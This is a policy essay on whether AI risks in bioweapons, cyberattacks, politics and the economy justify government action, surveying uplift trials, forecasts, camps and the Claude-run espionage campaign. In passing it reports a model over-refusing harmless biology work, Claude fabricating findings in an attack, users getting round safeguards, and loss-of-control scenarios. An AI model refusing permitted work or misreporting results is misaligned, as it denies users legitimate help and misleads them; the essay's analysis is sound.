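# Do AI Risks in Biology, Politics, Cybersecurity and the Economy Justify Government Intervention at All?

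## What is being asked, and what would count as a justification?

Companies now sell general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models that write software, analyse biological data, answer questions on almost any subject and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. People in law, economics and politics widely debate whether governments should respond with new measures, and on what grounds. The case for action usually rests on four areas: biological weapons, political life, cyberattacks, and jobs and markets. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer for policymakers by Curl and Rozenshtein, reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them.

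Most of the literature concerns which rules to write. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), for instance, argues that a statute should cover the large companies that build AI models, rather than the models or their uses. Only someone who already wants a statute needs to settle that. The earlier question is whether the risk warrants any new state action.

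Politicians disagree about whether AI risks justify government intervention at all. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, came close to saying that they do not. On two Sunday television programmes he opposed a moratorium on AI development and said that companies had a corporate responsibility to make their products safe (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI down if needed (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

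### The range of interventions

Intervention means new state action aimed at AI, and the word covers measures that have very little in common. From mildest to strongest, roughly:

| Intervention | Example | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Wider official statistics on jobs lost to AI | Staff time, and answers to surveys |
| Funding research and defence | Public money for faster vaccine development | Taxes |
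| Transparency rule | California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Large developers publish their safety practices and report critical incidents |
| Liability rule | The proposed federal AI LEAD Act | Developers and deployers pay when a user's application of an AI system causes harm |
| Export control | US limits on sales of advanced AI chips, first announced in 2022 | Chip companies give up some foreign customers |
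| Pre-release testing with a power to block | A federal regime on the model of aircraft certification | Developers submit models to outside testers and may lose the right to release them |
| Licensing | Government approval before any very large training run | Nobody trains such a model without permission |
| Ban | City bans on facial recognition by government agencies | The covered activity stops |

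Curl and Rozenshtein describe most of these. The job statistics and the testing regime are proposals from *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Reason, a libertarian magazine, published criticism of the AI LEAD Act.

The order is only rough, because a strict intervention can have a narrow scope. Minneapolis's ban on facial recognition applies only to that city's agencies, while a licence requirement for large training runs would apply to every frontier developer in the country. Bans can also be much broader. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to pause advanced AI and prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

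The bar for intervening "at all" is low for research funding. A grant for a better vaccine restricts nobody, costs a known sum, and can end with the next budget, so even a modest chance that it helps might justify it. The bar is much higher for licensing, which would give officials the power to stop otherwise lawful work. Licensing would delay harmless projects along with dangerous ones, and mistakes would be hard to spot because nobody can examine a model that was never trained.

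A Quinnipiac poll, cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), found that 91 percent of Americans want the United States to establish safety guardrails for AI. We can learn little from this broad agreement that government should do something, because respondents could have had almost any row of the table in mind.

### What doing nothing new would leave in place

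Even if a government adds no new rules, many existing laws apply to AI. A company faces the same lawsuits whether its hiring software or its managers discriminate. Negligence and fraud law work the same way, and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, wants courts to keep applying those principles "regardless of whether the source is human or machine". Breaking into someone else's computer has been a federal crime in the United States since the 1980s, whether a person types the commands or an AI agent does. Export law restricts who may buy advanced chips.

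These laws have some force. Clearview AI scraped billions of images from sites such as Facebook to build a facial recognition database. Plaintiffs sued under Illinois's biometric privacy statute and the privacy laws of several other states, and the case ended in a $50 million settlement. Illinois passed that statute in 2008, long before the current generation of AI.

So the dispute is about adding something aimed at AI in particular. But the line between existing law and new intervention is blurry. California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act were interventions when their governors signed them in 2025, and they are now part of the status quo. Lawyers also disagree about which laws are "generally applicable", meaning that they cover conduct whatever tool someone uses. This matters because Congress may override, or "preempt", state AI laws while sparing the generally applicable ones.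 LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* predicts that four specialists might well give four different answers about what that exception covers.

Some proposals described as light-touch would change existing law. The White House's March 2026 framework includes the principle that developers should not be held responsible for a third party's misuse of their tools, The Fulcrum reports. Writing that principle into statute would take a possible legal claim away from people injured in cases where a court might now find the developer negligent. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) has asked Congress to preempt state laws on the design, development and training of models. These are acts of government too, so their supporters need to justify them just as supporters of licensing do.

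### The economic vocabulary

Most of the argument over AI borrows from economists' standard account of when state action is worth considering. The central idea in that account is market failure, where voluntary exchange leaves people worse off than some feasible alternative would.

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Brookings' *Why do we have government regulations, and how can we improve them?* gives the textbook case of a factory whose waste harms a fishery downstream. With AI, a developer might sell access to a model to a customer who uses it to break into a hospital's network. The patients whose operations are cancelled that week had no part in the sale. Private bargaining can sometimes fix an externality if the parties are few, know their rights and can negotiate cheaply. The patients and the developer can't bargain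 in advance, because nobody knows which hospital will be attacked.

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, give a formula that makes it easy to see where an externality drops out of a firm's arithmetic. They write the risk-adjusted value of an AI investment as

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

where E(X) is the expected return to the firm, σ(X) is the standard deviation of that return, and λ measures how much the firm dislikes uncertainty. Take some invented numbers. A release has an expected profit of $100 million with a standard deviation of $60 million, and λ is 0.5, so the release is worth 100 − 0.5 × 60 = $70 million to the firm. Now suppose that it also puts an expected $200 million of harm on strangers. The firm's figure is still $70 million, and it still releases, unless a court, an insurer or a regulator finds some way to send it the bill.

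However, economists don't usually call a bystander's loss a market failure when it comes through prices. A translator who loses clients to a cheaper AI service suffers a real harm, but the clients gain at least part of what she loses. An economic case for government action on jobs therefore has to differ from one for action on bioweapons.

Information asymmetry means that one side of a deal knows something important that the other doesn't. Drug makers know more than patients about side effects, which is much of the reason drugs need approval. Likewise, an AI developer knows how its model performed on tests of whether it helps with weapons, but a bank that buys access may not.

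A public good is something people can use without using it up, and that nobody can easily keep others from using. A reliable published method for testing whether a model can help design a pathogen would be one. Every developer and government could use it, so no single company has much reason to pay for it.

Government failure is state action that makes things worse than leaving the problem alone, through ignorance, capture or abuse. Environmental review of US energy projects began as a remedy for an externality, but Brookings judges that the delays now cost far more than the harm to local communities that the reviews were meant to prevent. A possible AI case comes from Dean Ball, who drafted much of the White House's AI Action Plan of 2025. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he criticises US officials for imposing global export controls on frontier models with about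 90 minutes' notice. Foreign partners had told him they feared the Americans would switch the models off when they got angry, and the controls made that fear come true. Ball also sees some real security concern behind the decision, so it is debatable whether it was a failure on balance.

Finally, marginal risk is the risk AI adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. A chatbot that recites a microbiology textbook adds little, because the textbook is in the library, but a model that works out why a novice's experiment failed might add quite a lot. A frightening transcript isn't enough to distinguish these cases. That requires comparing what a person can do with the model to what the same person could do with a search engine.

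### A test in four steps

Put together, these ideas give a test. New state action has a justification if:

1. AI adds a serious risk to people who did not accept it.
2. Private arrangements and existing law leave much of that risk in place.
3. Some feasible state action would reduce it at a cost below the benefit.
4. Acting now beats waiting.

"Adds" refers to marginal risk, and "did not accept" refers to externality. Someone who knowingly lets an experimental AI agent manage their own savings has a weaker claim to state protection than the hospital patients do.

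Liability, insurance and company promises bear on the second condition, and how well they work depends on the harm. A lawsuit can compensate the victim of a biased loan decision but does much less about a deliberate pandemic. Ball, who calls himself a regulation sceptic, mocked the idea of using liability for such an attack in a 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, saying that the terrorist is liable and that he looks forward to suing Al-Qaeda.

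The third condition requires comparing the market as it is with the government as it is, because comparing an ideal version of one with a flawed version of the other would decide the result in advance. This comparison can only be made for a particular measure, not for regulation in general. The US programme against acid rain, which capped power plants' emissions and let the plants trade allowances, produced benefits worth around 40 times its costs. But Curl and Rozenshtein warn that a rule nobody can enforce may be worse than no rule, since it creates an illusion of oversight and burdens only the firms that comply.

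Timing is a separate condition because a measure can do more good than harm and still be premature. Both sides appeal to irreversibility. Prevention beforehand (ex ante) is more valuable when lawsuits and prosecutions afterwards (ex post) can't undo the harm, as with deaths from an engineered virus. But early rules can also be hard to undo. Ball writes that "regulation invites path dependency," and he worries about locking in a bad arrangement before anyone understands the technology.

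An intervention that fails any of the four conditions lacks an economic case. The amount of evidence needed for each condition depends on the intervention. Information-gathering is unusual in that better statistics on job losses, for example, may be worth having because nobody yet knows whether the first condition holds.

The test also leaves open who bears the burden of proof. Bullock (2026) describes two poles. Under "permissionless innovation", the government enforces existing law and encourages voluntary standards, and anyone who wants more intervention must justify it. Under the precautionary principle, developers must show that their systems are safe before they proceed. When evidence is thin, the choice between these defaults can decide the outcome by itself, and much of the disagreement over AI is about that choice.

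### Grounds that do not rest on economics

Many people would think that some of these questions have answers that don't depend on weighing costs and benefits. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain people against their will only to prevent harm to others. This harm principle permits action against someone who builds a weapon with AI, and it rules out protecting adults from their own choice of chatbot. It is harder to apply to the developer, who is one step removed from the harm. *Reason* holds that people are responsible for their misuse of tools, with AI as with firearms. Ball, though sceptical, thinks that an AI company still has a responsibility to mitigate well-known dangers. Mill's principle doesn't obviously decide between these views. The answer seems to depend on how foreseeable the misuse was and how much it would have cost the company to prevent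 it, which are much the same questions a court would ask in a negligence case.

A second ground is public security, which many political philosophers consider a basic duty of the state to its citizens, whether or not a market has failed. Amodei calls the state's interest in protecting its population legitimate and often existential, but also warns that too much state power leads to tyranny. If security is such a duty, defending against biological and cyber attacks is the government's job almost by definition. That doesn't make any particular defence programme a good one, because it may not work.

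Protecting rights can justify government action even when the economic costs exceed the benefits. Police facial recognition might solve enough crimes to more than cover its cost, and a city might still ban it to protect privacy. Amodei wants to prohibit the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons on similar grounds. But rights also limit what the state can do. Federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California, reasoning that such broad laws could deter parody and satire, which the US Constitution protects.

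### The main camps

**Existing law suffices.** The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and ICLE usually represent this view, though neither recommends doing nothing. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Cato's Londono (2026) favours light-touch rules that address core concerns. ICLE's Kristian Stout wants governments to set clear rules against specific misuse and avoid general oversight of AI systems. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) also thinks identity checks on customers who want the most sensitive capabilities are at least worth considering.

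The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of a model, because whether an output does harm depends on where and how someone uses it. They would focus on reducing uncertainty and building general resilience, so that society can better absorb harm.

Ball thinks governments should **act when the evidence is strong**. He told 80,000 Hours that being 60 or 70 percent confident in a picture of the future is not enough to impose policy on many people. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic AI risks. A year later he supported the milder SB 53, partly because OpenAI's o1 model had since convinced him that capabilities were about to climb quickly. He makes exceptions for biosecurity and cybersecurity, where he thinks governments should build defences early.

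Yoshua Bengio and Amodei think governments should **act before a catastrophe**. Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, backed SB 1047. Amodei now wants testing to be mandatory and the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

The last two camps are closer than their labels suggest. In 2023 and 2024 Amodei also thought binding rules were premature, because no one could yet say what form the risks would take, and he supported only transparency. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model turned out to be extraordinarily good at hacking. Ball was struck by the same model, and wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (2026) that the state would of course have a major role in the future of AI. They still seem to disagree about how far to trust the government that would do the testing. Ball is alarmed by a voluntary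 federal testing programme that the intelligence agencies mostly run and whose details are classified. Both men also have a stake in the answer, since Amodei runs a company that his rules would cover and Ball announced in 2026 that he was joining OpenAI.

The camps also don't follow party lines very well. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, makes a conservative case for targeted rules in *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argues that markets depend on rules, and that delay in regulating social media entrenched a few powerful firms.

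Another risk, loss of control, often comes up alongside the four areas. In this scenario, AI systems pursue aims that their developers did not intend, and people can no longer correct or stop them. Amodei includes it in his list for mandatory testing, along with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Ball thinks the chance of a model turning on humanity is low but not zero. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, suspects that how plausible people find this scenario is often the best single predictor of their views on AI governance. If he is right, two people could agree about all four areas and still disagree about a licensing bill because they differ on loss of control.

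## Does AI make biological attacks more likely?

Biological weapons use living organisms, or toxins that organisms make, to spread disease or death. AI could enable more people to attempt an attack, by coaching someone with little training through work that used to need an expert. It could also make the worst possible attack worse, by helping skilled people make something more dangerous than any known agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a frontier model from September, has a threshold for each risk. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can replace the few specialists needed to develop a new one.

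The risk also depends on the kind of AI. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and can give advice in plain language. Biological design tools learn from data on genes, proteins or other molecules, and they propose new ones or predict how they will behave. A novice can use a chatbot but would hardly know how to use a design tool. So chatbots mostly affect how many people could attempt an attack, while design tools mostly affect how bad the worst attack could be. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a Japanese article, recounts that a drug-discovery AI produced 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours when it was set to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. But these molecules were only computer designs, and they were chemicals rather than germs.

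The two kinds of AI are also merging. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, describes AI agents that have a language model as their "brain" and use biological tools and laboratory robots. But nearly all the public experiments have tested chatbots with novices, so they provide much more evidence about the first danger than about the second.

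### Early studies of planning

The first experiments tested whether a chatbot helps people plan an attack on paper. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of RAND, a US research organisation, had 15 teams of three play the attackers in four scenarios. All the teams could use the internet, and some also had a chatbot. Experts judged how viable the plans were, and the difference between teams with and without a chatbot was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.64). RAND concluded that the models of the time had not measurably changed the risk. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought this might overstate the result, because the study covered only planning. Fifteen teams are also too few to detect anything but a large effect.

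OpenAI published a bigger study the same winter, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, all of whom could use the internet, and gave a random half of each group GPT-4 as well. Answers from those with GPT-4 were more accurate, by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies used models from 2023, so they provide very little evidence about the models on sale now.

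### Virology tests and the companies' precautions

In 2025 the non-profit SecureBio and its partners introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment failed, but excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question requires picking out every true statement from a list of four to ten, which is hard enough that expert virologists average only 22 percent in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent and beat 94 percent of the virologists (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026).

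Around the same time, the companies began to treat their own models as possibly dangerous. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that the company had applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help they were meant to prevent. A month later, in June, OpenAI's head of safety systems said he expected some successors of o3 to reach the company's "high" level of biological risk (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it was adding safeguards while it continued to study what novices could do in a laboratory. In July it classified its ChatGPT agent as high risk as a precaution.

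Neither company had shown that a novice could build a weapon with its model. In Anthropic's own trials, its model had notably helped novices plan how to acquire one, but Zhang and colleagues point out that such trials typically had only eight to ten participants. The companies acted because they couldn't rule out the danger, which is a much lower standard than proving it.

### A hands-on trial

The best evidence on physical laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial by the research group Active Site. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google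 DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants were trained only in safety and chatbot use. They had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was the share of people who finished the three core tasks:

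| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

That is five people out of 76 and four out of 77. The models plainly didn't enable most novices to succeed, but because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

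Other measures were a little more favourable to the models. The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the control group. They also got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they devised after the trial, and estimated that LLM access made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a huge effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but leaves open anything from a slight reduction in success to a bit more than a doubling.

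### Why the tests and the laboratory disagree

Zhang and colleagues got a very different result when the work was done entirely on a computer. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them, and found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with LLMs also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had attempted. The models were from the same generation as those used in Active Site's study.

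This is partly because laboratory work needs "tacit" skill, which people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any chatbot. Watching someone handle cells seems to teach more than reading about it.

Novices may also be bad at getting help from AI models. Experts wrote the test questions in technical language and included the relevant details, whereas a beginner may not know which details matter or notice when an answer is wrong. In the computer study, models alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices apparently failed to get the best answers the models could give. In the laboratory, 40 percent of the LLM group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong.

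The third explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In one Active Site task, participants had to choose the right materials, which they could do at a computer, and then assemble them at the bench. Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the LLM group who requested the right materials. Only 12 of them finished, so hands-on skill looked like the obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reread the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (SecureBio and RAND, 2026) and found that just 29 people had used a combination and method that could work. If they are right, the success rate at the bench was up to 41 percent (12 of 29) instead of 21 percent (12 of 56). They add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, which is a reason to expect more uplift from a repeat of the trial. But they checked only the newer models' advice, and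 nobody knows how well novices would do with it.

A test is cheap and a company can rerun it on every model, so it is useful for tracking what models know, but it can't show whether a person could use that knowledge. A hands-on trial can, but it takes months, and the models it studied are out of date by the time the results are published. It also measures how the average volunteer performs, while the worry is about the rare person with unusual talent or persistence. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, so even a participant who finished had not shown that they could have done it alone.

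### The models of 2026

The newest planning trials have still found little uplift from AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports one run for Amazon. In its biology part, 139 people who had taken some college biology wrote attack plans using either a search engine or a model that Amazon had not yet released. Experts graded the plans without knowing which tool each person had used. Uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revisions of an earlier plan. The trial found no material uplift in biology. The same method did find material uplift for radiological weapons, so it is able to detect an effect. The biology result covers only one unnamed model and plans that nobody carried out.

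Anthropic ran an uplift trial with Mythos Preview in which participants planned a catastrophic biological scenario. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's testing, expert graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and credible enough to carry out.

Anthropic's September document is more worrying, though harder to interpret. Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test. In the summary, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities. In the detailed discussion, it is more cautious, writing that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has these capabilities and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier, weaker models as if they did. The second wording, which describes a precaution, fits the published evidence better. OpenAI likewise treats its GPT-5.6 models as high-risk in biology and chemistry.

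Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, the threshold for the worst possible outcome. Biology experts who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved them real time. None of the experts has yet rated any model as equal to a world-leading specialist. Mythos 5.1 made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, presented guesses as figures, and rarely produced new ideas. But models are getting closer to the threshold. Anthropic had already called the same conclusion about the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, that model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

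The reviewers also noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward. This fits a suggestion in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask precise questions and check the answers. Hong and colleagues looked for this pattern in the cell-growing task and didn't find it, but almost all their participants were close to novices, so we still know little about the people who might benefit most.

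All this evidence supersedes the reassurances from 2024 and the test scores from 2025, but not the Active Site trial, because nobody has published a hands-on trial of similar size with 2026 models.

### What experts expect

No experiment can measure the chance of an actual epidemic, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3 percent, or about one such epidemic every 330 years. Assuming that LLMs had reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, the median expert said 1.5 percent, or about one every 67 years.

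The experts also thought that two measures together would remove most of the increase. Their median estimate fell to about 0.4 percent if companies kept their strongest models proprietary and hard to trick into giving dangerous answers, and governments required DNA makers to screen their orders.

Most of the experts expected that models would not match the virologists until at least 2030, but when SecureBio ran the test, o3 already matched them. The experts were assuming a link between test scores and real danger, and the Active Site trial has since made that link look weaker, so o3's result doesn't make the current risk 1.5 percent. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates after seeing the trial's results. They also said that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift,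 they would expect the chance of an outbreak to double.

The experts underestimated how quickly models would pass the test and overestimated how much models would help novices with lab work. The generalists predicted the trial's results better than the specialists did. The 0.3 and 1.5 percent figures are estimates rather than measurements, so the difference between them is unreliable, though economists can still use such figures as rough inputs. The experts' view seems more reliable on three broader points: the risk is small in any one year, better models could multiply it, and ordinary precautions could reverse most of that increase.

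### Skill, materials and intent

Sceptics think AI gives attackers information they never really lacked. Information about pathogens has been in libraries for decades, yet biological attacks have remained very rare. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but as far as anyone knows its biological attacks killed nobody. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that experienced teams hold the know-how, that it is very hard to pass on, and that this held back even state programmes. An attacker also needs materials and equipment, which a chatbot can't supply, and has to want to kill large numbers of strangers.

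Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for SecureBio in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the sceptics treat very different skills as one. Someone without a teacher can learn basic techniques in weeks and learn to follow a protocol in weeks to months, but learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills, which hundreds of thousands of students and amateurs already have.

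The Active Site trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for the reason the sceptics give, so basic skills are easier to pick up than the sceptics think. But only nine of the 153 participants finished the core tasks after up to 156 hours each, so combining those skills is harder than the reply implies.

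The sceptics' best argument is probably that few people want to cause a pandemic, and AI has no obvious effect on that number. But the more people are able to cause one, the more likely it is that some of them will want to. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30,000 people could make a dangerous agent and that each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any given year. There would be one attempt about every 33 years. If AI raised the number of capable people to 300,000, there would be one about every three years. This assumes that the newcomers would be no more malicious than today's experts. They might well be worse, because a long scientific career filters out some dangerous people and surrounds the rest with colleagues.

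Trained people account for some of the worrying use of AI so far. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons, according to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*. That description doesn't show that the scientists intended harm, and it would also fit much defensive work.

AI companies may also have a motive to exaggerate the danger, because calling its own product dangerous makes a company look impressive. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), wonders whether some of the alarm is hype before a stock market listing, and suspects that the truth is somewhere in the middle. But safeguards annoy paying customers, and independent researchers at SecureBio and RAND are also worried.

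### Models, DNA or public health?

Even if AI adds some risk, that alone doesn't justify regulating AI, because governments could also make the materials harder to get or an outbreak easier to stop.

DNA synthesis is the obvious place to limit materials. Before companies ship made-to-order DNA to laboratories, they can compare the order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening adds little more than some paperwork for honest researchers, but it may stop an attacker who has perfect instructions from getting the DNA they need. Screening works well only if nearly every company does it, because buyers can otherwise go to one that doesn't. Companies that screen also bear costs that their competitors avoid. These are fairly standard reasons to require screening by law. Gounder points to gaps in the US rules on both DNA screening and risky research.

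AI could also weaken screening. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, AI agents have beaten the median human expert at tasks that involve evading it. On Anthropic's version of such a test, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, and the company doubts that the scores show whether a design would work in reality. Still, a screening rule would need regular updates as models improve, and it would not stop an attacker who gets a pathogen some other way.

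Public health measures, such as disease surveillance, faster vaccines and cleaner indoor air, limit the damage from an outbreak whatever its source. They matter most against attackers whom nobody can stop from getting materials. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises an analysis which finds that limits on information and materials may stop lone attackers, but that other countries mostly have to deter state programmes. Jetelina notes that AI can help with disease surveillance. But these defences cost a lot of public money and take years to build, and people die before they take effect.

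The case for screening and vaccine research does not depend on settling the argument about uplift. The experts put the yearly risk at 0.3 percent even without the AI capabilities they were asked to imagine, and natural epidemics add to that risk. If this is enough to justify the cost of both interventions, AI only makes them more urgent.

Action on models needs more evidence, because it can also block legitimate research. The questions that help an attacker overlap heavily with the ones that help a medical researcher. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on Claude Fable 5, its public model, by about 85 percent because it had been stopping too much harmless work. Virology and toxicology stayed off limits. Anthropic offers vetted biomedical researchers a version of the newer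 Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). That seems a sensible compromise, but Anthropic's competitors don't have to copy it. Safeguards also don't always work. In the computer study, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information out of models despite the safeguards, and anyone who can download a model can try to remove them.

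One advantage of regulating models rather than the other targets is that an AI company may see weeks of questions before a DNA company sees an order. Anthropic found its five cases by looking at such use. The evidence so far reasonably supports requiring developers to test for biological uplift and monitor for misuse. It is much weaker support for requiring a licence to train models, because the hands-on results are so modest and old. Governments could improve the evidence fairly cheaply by paying for a larger laboratory trial with current models and participants who already know some biology.

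## Has AI made cyberattacks bad enough to concern the state?

People break into computers every day, so the evidence on AI-assisted cyberattacks includes real harm as well as tests, whereas there is no AI-assisted epidemic to study. The evidence on cyberattacks is still patchy, because victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, and many would rather not talk about a breach.

### How AI changes attack and defence

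An attacker needs a weakness, such as a flaw in a program, an exposed password or a forgotten server. Finding and exploiting weaknesses used to take skilled people a lot of time, which protected many small organisations because they weren't worth the trouble. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking into a dental practice costs a criminal $2,000 in labour and brings in $1,000 on average, so criminals don't try. If an AI agent cuts the cost to $100, every similar practice becomes a worthwhile target, even though the agent does nothing that a human hacker couldn't. AI also enables attacks by people who lack the skill to do the work themselves.

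The same ability helps defenders, because a software maker that finds a flaw first can issue a patch (an update that removes it). Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November 2026 that major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the volunteers and companies behind Linux, which runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" that they will have to apply quickly, The Record reported.

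NCSC officials have given different answers on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Dave Chismon, one of its technical chiefs, thinks it helps attackers more for now. An attack either works or fails, so an AI agent gets a clear signal to learn from, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender works on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a human has to weigh each step (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The NCSC's annual review argues that defenders keep the structural advantage if they invest, because they own the systems and can monitor and change them. Chismon and the review could both be right if his view applies to the next year or two and the review's applies to the longer run.

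Money may matter more than either argument suggests. Drew Breunig, whom Willison (2026) quotes in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, noticed that one recent model kept finding more flaws the longer it ran, and concluded that defenders must outspend attackers on finding them. A small hospital could not do that on its own, but thousands of hospitals run the same software, so one search could protect them all. That makes the search a public good, and each hospital has a reason to let somebody else pay for it.

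### From AI-run espionage to Mythos Preview

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic described what it believed was the first large cyberattack that an AI had mostly carried out. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one example, a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing work that had taken Claude up to four hours.

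The campaign showed that AI could save attackers labour, but gave little evidence that it let them do something new. The group failed to breach most of its targets and relied on standard tools that anyone can get. As a well-funded state group, it could presumably have hired more hackers instead of using Claude. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so people had to check everything.

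Five months later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't put it on general sale. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that Anthropic had suggested the model was too dangerous for public release. Anthropic gave access to a limited group of companies in critical industries so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before others had a similar model. President Trump signed an executive order on AI in June.

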